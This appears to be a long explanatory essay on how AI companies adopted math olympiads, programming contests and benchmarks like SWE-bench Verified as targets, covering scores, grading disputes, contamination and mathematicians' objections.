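OpenAI brought the AIME into product announcements in September 2024, when it introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, the post presenting o1's results, the company explained that it used the 2024 AIME because leading models did too well on MATH for that benchmark to separate them. GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous main model, solved 12% of the AIME questions.

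OpenAI gave three scores for o1 on the same exam:

| How o1 produced its answer | Average score out of 15 | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at each question | 11.1 | 74% |
| The most common answer in 64 attempts | 12.5 | 83% |
| The best of 1,000 attempts, as ranked by a trained scoring model | 13.9 | 93% |

OpenAI said the top score, 13.9, would place a student among the best 500 in the US, although the model reached it using a thousand attempts, which no student gets.

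The AIME suited companies well because it was harder than MATH, a program could grade it in seconds, and many Americans who work in technology had taken it in school. Within three months, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba reported AIME scores for their reasoning models. In December, OpenAI reported a score of 96.7% for its next model, o3, so the exam already left little room for later models to improve.

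Alexander Wei of OpenAI later described the sequence of tests as a ladder, in which each step takes a top human about ten times as long per problem as the one before. A problem takes about six seconds in GSM8K (a set of grade-school word problems), a minute in MATH, ten minutes in the AIME and a hundred minutes in the IMO. The IMO was the next test on this ladder, and the first that was famous outside the field.

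### Two scores of 35 in 2025

The 2025 IMO took place in July on Australia's Sunshine Coast. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported 35 points out of 42, with full marks on the first five problems and none on the sixth. That was the cutoff for gold, which 67 of the 630 students reached, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025).

Both companies used general-purpose language models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Neither model had internet access or tools, including Lean, and both worked within the students' time limits. This was a large change from the year before. OpenAI described its system as an experimental reasoning model that it had not built for the IMO. Google used a version of Gemini Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning at once and combines them. Google had trained the model further on proofs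 and multi-step problems, and gave it a selection of good solutions to earlier problems and general advice on tackling the IMO. OpenAI had also collected high-quality mathematics data for training, so the difference in preparation may have been smaller than it appeared from the two announcements.

Willison notes that only six students fully solved Problem 6 and another 55 earned partial credit. OpenAI's model submitted nothing for it. Wei said the model "knew" that it didn't have a correct solution, which he considered an encouraging sign.

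The result surprised forecasters, since prediction markets had put low odds on a gold in 2025. It also settled the main question in the bet in Yudkowsky's favor. It did not meet the terms of the IMO Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize, because both models were secret and neither wrote its proofs in Lean. The companies had adopted the medal as a goal, but not the conditions of openness and machine checking set by its original backers.

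It is less clear how much the scores revealed about the models. In *We didn’t learn much from the IMO*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses difficulty ratings by the olympiad coach Evan Chen, whose scale runs up to 50. Five of the 2025 problems were rated 25 or less, which had happened only once before since 2000. The sixth was rated 50, a rating only two other problems had received in that time. Because no problem fell between those levels, the contest could only place the models' ability somewhere from medium to "brutal". Epoch AI considered the five solutions a gain in reliability and saw no evidence of a new kind of ability.

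The models went from needing hand-translated problems and three days of computing to working in ordinary language within 4.5-hour sessions. That was a real advance, even if the problems seem to have been fairly easy by IMO standards.

### Official and self-arranged grading

IMO coordinators marked Gemini's proofs as they mark students' proofs, under an arrangement with Google. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed Gemini's 35 points and said the graders found the solutions clear and mostly easy to follow. OpenAI arranged for three former IMO medallists to grade its own model's proofs independently and then agree on every score.

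The strongest objection to OpenAI's procedure came from a competitor, Thang Luong of Google DeepMind. He pointed out that outsiders did not have access to the IMO's marking guidelines, and that OpenAI's score, which came from full marks on five problems, would have been a silver with one point less. But OpenAI posted its proofs online at once, so anyone could look for mistakes. Colin Fraser, a data scientist, found one of the proofs "impenetrable" but thought Google's proof of the same result was good.

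Dolinar said the IMO's official grading could confirm only that a company's proofs were correct, and that the IMO could not check how much computing power the company had used, whether people had helped, or whether the result was repeatable. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, a mathematician called the companies' tests "a computerized approximation of the exam".

The mathematician Terence Tao explained why the conditions matter by imagining changes to the students' contest. A team leader could give the students several days, rewrite the questions in a more convenient form, or let all six work together. The leader could also submit only the best of their six solutions, or quietly withdraw the team if none is good. With such changes, a team that would struggle to win bronze under the normal rules might reliably win gold. Tao declined to comment on self-reported results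 from any company that had not disclosed its method in advance.

Tao's warning applies most strongly to comparisons between companies, or between a model and a student. It matters less when judging whether a machine can write these proofs at all, because most people couldn't solve an IMO problem even under any of his relaxed rules.

### The dispute over when to announce

The companies had equal scores but could still compete to announce first. Wei announced OpenAI's result on X on Saturday, 19 July, at about 1 a.m. in California, which was 6 p.m. in eastern Australia. The closing ceremony had ended, but the students' closing party hadn't begun. Google announced its result on Monday.

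Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said his company had waited to publish its results because the IMO's board had asked all AI labs to wait. He said the board wanted independent experts to verify the results first and the students to receive "the acclamation they deserved". Google published once it had permission. Willison repeated a rumor that Google had only been waiting for its publicity department, then corrected it.

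Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company had spoken to a member of the IMO's board before announcing its result. The member asked OpenAI to wait until after the award ceremony, and it did. "At no point did anyone request that we announce later than that," he wrote. Brown also said that OpenAI wasn't part of the official arrangement because it had declined an invitation, about two months earlier, to a version of the contest in Lean. He said the company was working on reasoning in ordinary language and nobody had offered it an ordinary-language option.

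Both accounts can be true. Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, reported that the cooperating companies met IMO representatives on 16 July and agreed to announce nothing before 28 July. OpenAI wasn't at that meeting and may not have known about the agreement, but it could easily have asked other people besides one board member. Myers reported that IMO coordinators generally thought companies should wait at least a week after the closing ceremony, and he described the early announcement as rude.

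Oliver Nash, who had worked on DeepMind's 2024 entry, wrote on the IMO Grand Challenge's forum that his team had promised to stay silent until the contest was over. In a thread started by Jiang (2025), *openai claiming gold medal results*, Nash called the IMO "a kids event" and said the students should have time to celebrate before companies advertised.

OpenAI announced its result in the middle of the night, within hours of the ceremony, even though the timing made no difference to what either model could do and OpenAI didn't plan to release its model for months. The rush is hard to explain except as a bid for publicity. The coverage wasn't entirely favorable. Dawn, a Pakistani daily, ran a report from the news agency AFP that opened by declaring that humans had beaten the machines, since five students had full marks.

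### Full marks in 2026

In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and the social media company RedNote (Xiaohongshu), announced that their AI systems had earned perfect scores at the IMO in Shanghai. Huawei's system is called Celia, and RedNote's is called dots-note-3.0. Only seven of the 666 students earned a perfect 42. According to an AFP report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, companies received the problems only after the students had finished and had to submit their answers within a time limit. RedNote said that the rules prohibited human help and that IMO organizers graded the answers.

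Huawei and RedNote were the first AI developers to announce official scores that year. Neither had Google's or OpenAI's reputation in AI, so they probably had more to gain from a well-known result. Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that RedNote entered the lightest of three models in its family, and the company said it would publish the model soon.

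| Year | System | Score | Gold cutoff | Who marked the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | 29 | Gowers and Myers |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 | 35 | Three former medallists, for OpenAI |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35 | 35 | IMO coordinators |
| 2026 | Celia; dots-note-3.0 | 42 | 29 | IMO organizers |

By then a company didn't need a special model to get full marks. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the 2026 IMO problems to four leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. He reported that each scored the full 42 points and wrote that AI had "officially moved well past IMO math".

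*DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), by Cline, which makes a coding assistant, reports a more detailed test of eight models without internet access. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 for $3.23, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 41 for $17.20. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much smaller model that anyone can download, scored 30 for 12 cents. The median student scored 16.

Those figures overstate how well the models would do in a single attempt and understate what the results cost. Cline ran each model several times and kept its best score on each problem. If a model fully solves a problem in 30% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. A contestant, by contrast, has to choose which attempt to hand in without seeing the marks. The prices also cover only the best run.

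The other weakness is the marking. Two AI models graded the proofs without knowing which model had written them, and a third settled disagreements. DeepSeek's 30 was one point above the cutoff, so a slightly stricter grader could have denied it gold. GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect 42 is more secure, because other groups got the same score from it under different conditions.

### From olympiads to open problems

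Once several companies can score the full 42 points, another perfect score attracts little attention. OpenAI had already turned to unsolved problems. In May 2026 it published a disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a later OpenAI post announcing ten more results, explains that the company found the disproof while evaluating an unreleased model. It was using open research problems as a test during development, much as it had used the AIME.

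OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026, and in early September it announced that the model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model had also resolved more than 100 other long-standing problems by 21 September, at a pace that surprised the company's own mathematicians.

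An open problem is an even better prestige target than an olympiad, although it isn't a contest-style benchmark because nobody knows the answer beforehand. Outsiders recognize the problem's name, and a proof is either right or wrong. Speed matters more because only one company can be first to solve it, while any number of companies can get a perfect olympiad score of 42. The competition now also affects people whose careers depend on solving the same problems.

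### How mathematicians responded

In February 2026, 11 mathematicians set their own test, called First Proof, which gave AI developers and amateurs a week to solve ten research problems. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* took the outcome as a sign that AI was not about to replace mathematicians. Results from the following autumn make that judgment look premature.

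Others objected to how companies presented mathematics. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, Harris (2026) explained in June why he had helped write a declaration on the matter, which grew out of a meeting in Leiden. He argued that the main purpose of mathematics is to expand human understanding, and that industry publicity gives a distorted picture of the field.

The argument became much more heated in September, when students at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) were organizing a weekend competition called the Mathathon. They invited a hundred teams to spend 40 hours trying to solve open problems with AI (Caltech Mathathon, 2026). Each team would then defend its results before leading mathematicians, who would judge how well the team understood them. The organizers planned to award some prizes at the event and more later, after mathematicians had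 time to check the work.

Hundreds of mathematicians signed the *Open Letter about the Mathathon* (2026), which called on the organizers to suspend the event. The first signatory was Tasmin Chu, a Caltech PhD student, and the Fields medallist Peter Scholze also signed. The letter accused AI companies of treating research mathematics as "an advertising opportunity" and of racing to announce proofs without doing the work that normally follows. Mathematicians explain their methods at conferences, train students and try not to overtake a colleague who is about to finish. When a company announces a result on social media, others have to check and explain it without pay or credit.

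The signatories expected the Mathathon to make this worse. Undergraduates might be unable to check what they produced, and the rules didn't require them to publish it. Anthropic and OpenAI were to supply $2 million in AI credits, or about $20,000 for each of the hundred teams. The signatories argued that no realistic system of research could give every mathematician that much. They also worried that taking part might damage the students' reputations.

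The complaint about unpaid work is the most convincing. Proofs in Lean reduce the work of checking, but someone still has to explain why a result is true and how it fits with the rest of the field. The Mathathon's oral defenses and delayed prizes would have addressed some of this, more than most company announcements do. The signatories were less convincing when they called it "empirically dubious" that AI could solve conjectures faster than people, because OpenAI reported its hundred-odd solutions less than two weeks later.

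On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration titled "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* connects it with the previous week's Navier–Stokes result. The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). In one of those responses, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argued that what counts as understanding has changed before. Mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups, for example, even though it fills thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. In his view, groups of people could learn to interpret AI proofs in the same way.

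Gowers, who had marked DeepMind's proofs in 2024, didn't sign either. *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026) begins with his attempt to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about age 11. He failed, but he learned a lot and discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers, which shows that a famous unsolved problem can be useful to people who have no chance of solving it.

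OpenAI asked several mathematicians to form an external advisory board. They and the company agreed to set up an independent group instead, at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (2026) announced its formation on 21 September. Its nine members, who include Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten, accept no payment, publish their recommendations and offer advice to any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics significantly. Their first task was to advise OpenAI on releasing its backlog of results, and the company drew on their recommendations when it published a large collection in October.

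The group can influence how companies announce results, but has no power over which problems they pursue or how fast. OpenAI said the group would not advise it on the pace of its internal progress (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI створює консультативну групу з математики*). Only one of the nine members, Camillo De Lellis, had signed the medallists' declaration. The group's advice may therefore reduce the harm from sudden announcements without slowing the race that the medallists objected to.

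### What happened to the students' contest

The IMO has carried on much as before. Students still work with pen and paper in a supervised room, and an AI's score doesn't affect theirs. Bradford (2026), a high-school student in New York who knows the olympiad community well, writes in *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?* that the best AI is probably better than any individual at solving olympiad problems, but that he has seen little effect on results in supervised contests. Students use AI to find solutions to old problems when they get stuck, and sometimes it finds a better one than theirs. GPT-6 took about three minutes to find a much cleaner solution to a problem that Bradford had invented and solved in forty minutes. In his experience, AI is still poor at writing good new problems, which the contests need every year.

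Unsupervised contests are more vulnerable to cheating. Canada used to offer a take-home exam called the Repêchage, which gave students another route to the national team. In its final year, students needed a perfect score to advance for the first time. The organizers suspected cheating and discontinued the exam.

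## How programming contests became a target for AI companies

Outsiders proposed the IMO as a goal before AI companies took it up, but the companies themselves were the first to target programming contests, largely because a computer can mark the answers. In 2022, a DeepMind system ranked slightly below the middle of the field in simulated contests. By August 2026, AI systems were outscoring the best human contestants.

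### From AlphaCode to Codeforces ratings

OpenAI's early coding model, Codex, could turn a plain-language description into a Python program, and it powered GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. Contest problems are harder because the contestant has to devise a method before writing the code. DeepMind built AlphaCode to solve them and described it in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022).

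The existing collections of contest problems had poor tests, with false-positive rates (how often wrong programs pass) between 30 and 60%. DeepMind added generated tests to its own collection, CodeContests, and brought the rate down to 4%. It also split the problems by date, so that everything AlphaCode trained on was older than the problems in its evaluation.

AlphaCode wrote up to a million programs for a problem and submitted ten, chosen by a selection procedure that people had designed. In ten Codeforces contests its average rank was in the top 54.3%, and DeepMind estimated its rating at 1238. A successor, AlphaCode 2, solved nearly twice as many problems and reached the 85th percentile, according to OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025).

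Codeforces ratings became a common way to present the performance of later models. In a paper, OpenAI reported ratings of 808 for GPT-4o, 1673 for o1 and 2724 for an early version of o3, which is in the 99.8th percentile. It calculated these ratings by simulating contests from the site's first division, all of them more recent than the models' training data.

These ratings are hard to compare across papers. AlphaCode's 1238 put it ahead of 72% of recently active users, but OpenAI's o1-preview, with a slightly higher 1258, was only in the 62nd percentile, presumably because the two companies counted different users. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on an NVIDIA model, lists GPT-5.2 at 2590, below the older o3. The report also places GPT-5.2 in the 99.9th percentile on Codeforces, but shows that it solved just 5.9% of the hard problems in a set from early 2025, the kind that separate the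 very best contestants.

### A hand-built strategy against a more general model

OpenAI entered the 2024 IOI with o1-ioi, a version of o1 that it had trained further on programming. Each IOI problem has subtasks, which are easier versions worth part of the 100 points, and contestants keep their best score on each one. OpenAI's engineers designed a strategy around these rules:

1. They split each problem into its subtasks, and o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for each.
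2. The model wrote further programs to produce random test inputs and to check that the inputs were valid, until it had 256 for each subtask.
3. The system ran the 10,000 programs on those inputs and grouped together the ones whose outputs always matched. Such programs probably use equivalent methods, so submitting several of them would waste attempts.
4. It ranked the groups with a trained scoring model and the results of the available tests. The engineers had tuned this ranking on problems from earlier years.
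5. It submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the same limit as for students, starting with the hardest subtasks.

OpenAI later gave the same six problems to o3, which had gone through much more reinforcement learning. This time the engineers didn't split up the problems. For each problem, the model wrote about 1,000 programs, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to write.

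| System and method of choosing submissions | Submissions per problem | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, random choice | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi, hand-built strategy | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi, no selection | 10,000 | 362 |
| o3, simple rule | 50 | 396 |

With 10,000 submissions, o1-ioi just passed the gold cutoff of about 360 points, so the model had often written a good program that the selection strategy failed to pick. o3 learned to check its own work during training. When a solution was hard to verify, it often wrote a second, slow but simple program and compared their outputs.

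With its full strategy, o1-ioi had a Codeforces rating of 2214, which is 510 points below o3's. By the standard Elo formula, a contestant rated that much higher should finish ahead about 95% of the time.

OpenAI concluded that o3's training had made the hand-built strategy unnecessary, which is true in the sense that o3 won gold without it. But OpenAI compared o3 without the strategy to o1-ioi with it, and o3 was a stronger model with more recent training data. The comparison doesn't show whether the strategy would have helped o3 too.

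Later work suggests that such strategies still help. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar strategy that a team at NVIDIA used with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Their system generated many programs, grouped them by behavior and ranked the groups, and it reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 IOI problems. The team chose a downloadable model partly because companies had claimed IOI golds "often with undisclosed methods".

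### The 2025 contests

A person won the first of that year's three big matches between people and AI, at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo. The Finals have an algorithm division, where problems have exact solutions, and a heuristic division, where contestants spend hours improving a program for a single optimization problem. Nobody knows the best possible answer to the heuristic problem, but a computer can still score every attempt.

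OpenAI entered a model in the heuristic division. *AI loses in coding duel* (heise online, 2025) describes the model as specially adapted. It led for most of the ten-hour contest. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, then overtook it and won by about 9.5%, according to *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (Government Technology, 2025). The model finished ahead of the other 11 people. OpenAI's models were not yet good enough for the algorithm division.

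At the IOI in Bolivia a few weeks later, OpenAI used a combination of general-purpose models that it had not trained for the contest. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025) reports that only five of the 330 students did better. Wizwand's *Competitive Programming on IOI 2025*, a collection of benchmark results, lists OpenAI at 533.29 points and the winning student at 591.23. OpenAI's system had the same time limit as the students and was allowed 50 submissions per problem.

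IOI's *General Assembly Minutes of the Meetings* (2025) record that only one company took part on site under supervision. Four others took part elsewhere, and the IOI couldn't say for certain how much people had intervened. OpenAI was probably one of the four, since it competed in the online track.

Delegates from the competing countries repeatedly complained that nobody had told them enough about the AI contest. Mexico's delegation asked how much the companies were paying. One committee member could not answer, and another said only that he felt it was not enough. Australia's delegation raised claims companies had made on social media about other competitions. In a straw poll, a solid majority were "mostly okay" with going ahead, on the understanding that it didn't commit them to future AI contests. The IOI's scientific committee wanted companies to bring their hardware to the contest in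 future so the IOI could enforce the limits itself.

The ICPC World Finals took place in Baku on 4 September, with tighter controls. OpenAI's system received the problems in the same PDF format as the students and sent its programs to an official judge, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). The system solved all 12 problems. GPT-5 solved 11, each on its first try according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World's Top Coding Contest* (2025), and an experimental model solved the last one on its ninth submission. ICPC rules add 20 minutes for each rejected program, so the eight failures would have added 160 minutes to a team's time. A team with that result would still have placed first, because no student team solved all 12.

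At the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals, Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 problems. It worked remotely under the organizers' guidance and started ten minutes after the students. Google DeepMind (2025) calculated that its combined time of 677 minutes would have put it in second place. That fits the standings kept by CPHOF, an archive of contest results, in which St. Petersburg State University won with 11 problems and the University of Tokyo came second with 10 in 1,116 minutes. Breuer (2025) reports in Google's *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that Gemini also solved Problem C, which no university team solved.

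Willison (2025) tried to find out whether the models could run the programs they wrote. An OpenAI researcher confirmed that OpenAI's models could, though without internet access. This seems fair, since the students could also test their programs. But it differs from that summer's IMO, where both companies' models achieved their scores without tools.

### The 2026 contests

Dębiak announced in 2025 that humanity had prevailed "(for now!)". An agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI then won a regular AtCoder heuristic contest against 804 people, using $1,300 of computing.

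AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) offered an extra 600,000 yen to any contestant who beat OpenAI's agent and came first, but nobody won it. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organizers chose a heuristic problem meant to favor people, but OpenAI's agent won easily over two days. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least several more days to match its score.

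OpenAI's system also won the algorithm division, solving all five problems and scoring 8,300 points to the runner-up's 4,300. This contest was harder than the earlier ones used in trials, where the system had typically solved everything within an hour. Here it took about three hours to solve one problem and longer to solve another. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) describes the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6, with a little added software that let it use more computation. It had no internet access.

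The leading AI result from the 2026 IOI in Tashkent was an unofficial one from NVIDIA. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's system scored 535.4 points. The best student, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, which Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) confirms. The cutoff for gold was 361.12, down from 438.3 the year before, so the problems were probably harder. NVIDIA ran the system during the contest, before the problems were public, and kept to the students' limits on time, submissions and internet access, but the IOI did not supervise the run.

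NVIDIA had built the system for this one contest, and it relied heavily on a hand-built procedure called GenCorrect. In each of five rounds, the model writes up to 200 programs, the software submits ten that differ as much as possible, and the model receives the scores before trying again, which uses up the 50 submissions. In earlier trials on the 2025 problems, training raised a small NVIDIA model's score from 130 points to 291, mostly by having it imitate worked solutions from a DeepSeek model. GenCorrect then raised the score to 468. For a much larger model, training added about 31 points and GenCorrect nearly 200. Contest-specific engineering still accounted for much of a winning score in 2026, although OpenAI's paper had given the impression that such engineering was finished.

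The ICPC apparently postponed its 2026 finals in Dubai. Its site for the event lists them for 4–9 April 2027, although its general page still listed them for November 2026.

| Contest | AI system | AI result | Best human result | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder 2025, heuristic | OpenAI, adapted model | 2nd | 1st, by 9.5% | Exhibition match at the finals |
| IOI 2025 | OpenAI, general-purpose models | 533.29 | 591.23 | Online; probably without a guarantee against human help |
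| ICPC 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5 and an experimental model | 12 of 12 | 11 | Official judge |
| ICPC 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 10 of 12 | 11 | Remote, under the organizers' guidance |
| AtCoder 2026, heuristic | OpenAI agent | 1st | 2nd | Exhibition match at the finals |
| AtCoder 2026, algorithm | OpenAI, comparable to GPT-5.6 | 8,300 | 4,300 | Exhibition match at the finals |
| IOI 2026 | NVIDIA, contest-specific system | 535.4 | 498.27 | None |

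### Former contestants and sponsors

Some of the people building these systems had been contestants. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, is a former ICPC world champion. He helped prepare the data for OpenAI's 2025 paper and explained the company's system on the livestream of the 2026 AtCoder finals. Dębiak had worked at OpenAI before he beat its model. Like the early programmers who played chess, they knew the game and respected people who were good at it. Their careers help explain why a Codeforces rating would have impressed colleagues, though two examples can't prove that former contestants chose the targets.

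AI companies also help fund the contests. According to Ars Technica's *Exhausted man defeats AI model in world coding championship* (2025), OpenAI sponsored the AtCoder finals in 2025. It sponsored them again in 2026. OpenAI also began sponsoring the IOI in 2025, after the olympiad had lost a major sponsor. The IOI's president, Sun Teck Tan, hoped that income from AI contests would pay for other projects.

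The IOI doesn't have much money. Its *International Committee Minutes of 9 February to 13 February Meetings* (2026) put central sponsorship at roughly 300,000 euros and note that two sponsors had recently withdrawn. The committee had not yet agreed to hold an AI contest that year, but it was already discussing what to charge AI entrants. AI was also making work for the committee, since 9 of the 57 problems proposed for the olympiad were poor AI-generated ones.

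The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI), a newer competition, publishes its entry fees for AI systems. Under IOAI's *AI Model Track* (2026), each organization could enter one system free and each sponsor two, and every additional system cost 25,000 euros. Companies could not withdraw after taking part, which prevents the quiet exits that Terence Tao had warned about at the IMO.

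Sponsorship probably has little effect on the scores, because hidden tests decide them. It has more influence on whether a match between people and AI takes place and how the organizers present it. At the 2026 ceremony, for example, AtCoder gave its sponsor two "humanity surrenders" awards.

Contests also help employers find programmers. Tan proposed an alumni network like LinkedIn, whose members would pay the IOI a tenth of one month's salary if they found a job through it. An AI company that sponsors a final meets people it may want to hire, and a strong result shows them that its work is worth joining.

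### From contests to code repositories

In its 2025 paper, OpenAI also tested its models on work closer to a programmer's job. One benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real open-source projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a problem, such as a bug, and has to change the code so it passes a set of tests. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after people checked the tasks in an older benchmark and removed faulty ones. The o3 model scored 22.8 percentage points higher than o1 on SWE-bench Verified.

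Repository tasks appealed to AI companies because they wanted to sell coding assistants, and customers need help with large existing codebases more often than with short puzzles. Contest ratings also had little room left to show improvement, since o3 was already ahead of 99.8% of people on Codeforces. Like contest problems, repository tasks can be marked automatically, although a team might still reject code that passes the tests. SWE-bench Verified soon became a standard item in release announcements.

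OpenAI dropped the SWE-bench Verified benchmark after about 18 months. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, published on 23 February 2026, explains that every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original programmer's fix or exact details of the problem statement for some of the tasks. The tasks came from public projects that companies had trained on.

The Chinese edition, OpenAI's *为何 SWE-bench Verified 已无法衡量前沿编程能力* (2026), gives figures for a second fault, tests that reject working solutions. The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had the fault, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks (16%). If a model could pass those tasks only by knowing in advance what the tests required, a model without that knowledge could not score much above 84%, and the best models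 were already close to that.

The two faults made each other worse, because a model that had seen the original fix could pass tests that rejected other correct solutions. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much a model had been exposed to the benchmark, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

Contests are better protected against contamination because they set new problems every year. NVIDIA could test its system on the 2026 IOI before anyone had published the answers, whereas SWE-bench Verified kept the same 500 public tasks. A contest loses this protection when its old problems become a fixed benchmark. Vals AI, which tests models independently, built a standing benchmark from IOI problems because leading models were beginning to saturate the IMO. Those IOI problems are now as open to contamination as any other public test.

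## The case that contests drive general progress

Many AI researchers think contests have done the field far more good than harm. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt writes that machine learning has advanced mainly through "competitive leaderboard climbing", or competing for higher places in public rankings of benchmark scores. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Alexander Wei of OpenAI hopes that methods developed for olympiad problems will "also apply to domains beyond math".

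Supporters make four arguments. Public scores on shared tasks let researchers build on one another's work. New contest problems can't have leaked into a model's training data. Hard problems lead researchers to general methods. And a public contest makes it harder for companies to exaggerate.

### Shared tasks and small improvements

The argument about shared tasks comes from speech recognition. In 1969 John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, published a letter accusing the field of attracting money through "deceit" and "glamour". He complained that researchers didn't build on earlier results, and that a typical one built an elaborate system that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, which made the work "an experience, not an experiment". According to Mark Liberman's *Fred Jelinek* (2010), an obituary of a speech-recognition pioneer, Pierce's letter stopped most American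 research on speech recognition. Three years earlier, a committee he chaired had stopped most American research on machine translation.

Jelinek, who joined IBM in 1972, turned the work into experiments. His group compared methods on the same training and test material and scored them by computer. In 1986 Charles Wayne, who was starting a speech-recognition program at DARPA, made this a competition between research groups. Each group got the same data and scoring rule, an arrangement that became known as the common task method.

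Some researchers complained that the constant testing made them feel they were back in kindergarten. But newcomers could join easily because the task and data were provided. Steady gains also gave DARPA a reason to keep funding the research for decades before anyone had a hugely successful product. By 2010, Liberman wrote, many small improvements had made speech recognition and translation workable in many applications, without any major breakthrough.

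Hardt finds the success of benchmarks more puzzling. Statisticians advise researchers to lock test data away, but machine-learning researchers put theirs online and tested against it as often as they liked. In theory this rewards luck. Suppose 1,000 models each have a true accuracy of 90%, and researchers test them on 10,000 images. If the models' mistakes are independent, the luckiest will score about 91%, and its makers will report an improvement even though it is no more accurate than the others.

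In practice, the best-scoring models usually were better. Hardt's summary is that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories such as frogs and trucks, and the models that did best on it were largely the ones that did best on the much bigger ImageNet. Researchers then built ImageNot, a dataset of messy web data that was the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

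The approach has also worked in science. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe the 2024 Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as the first for benchmark-driven research. AlphaFold had done well in CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have not yet made public.

All this counts as general progress only if a method that wins on the shared task is also better elsewhere. If rankings regularly changed on new data, decades of small gains would have produced little besides higher scores. In image recognition, the evidence suggests that they don't. But this supports shared scoring more than it supports olympiads, because people wanted speech recognition and translation for their own sake, whereas nobody needs the answer to an old olympiad problem. Computer chess also had public results and improved every year, but for decades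 most of the improvement was only in chess.

### What changed when models began to train on the web

Hardt himself thinks the old reasons for trusting rankings have weakened. In the ImageNet era, competitors trained on the same data. Language models train on huge collections of web pages, and outsiders can't tell how much material resembling the test went into each model's training. A worse model may rank first because it trained on more of that material.

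Hardt's remedy is to give every model the same practice material just before the test, but this works less well for reasoning, the ability contests are supposed to measure. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) explains that training one model on different sets of reasoning problems can produce substantially different scores, so the comparison depends on which set the testers pick. The paper proposes a version of the remedy that uses reinforcement learning and needs no separate practice set.

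When testers combine many tasks into one ranking, adding weaker models can also change which model leads. Suppose the ranking adds up each model's places, with the lowest total winning, and model A beats model B on two tasks out of three. A leads with 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, against B's 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. Now add two models that lose to both on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A's total rises to 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 and B's stays at 5, so B takes the lead although neither model has changed. The IMO avoids this problem because one contestant's points don't depend on who else enters.

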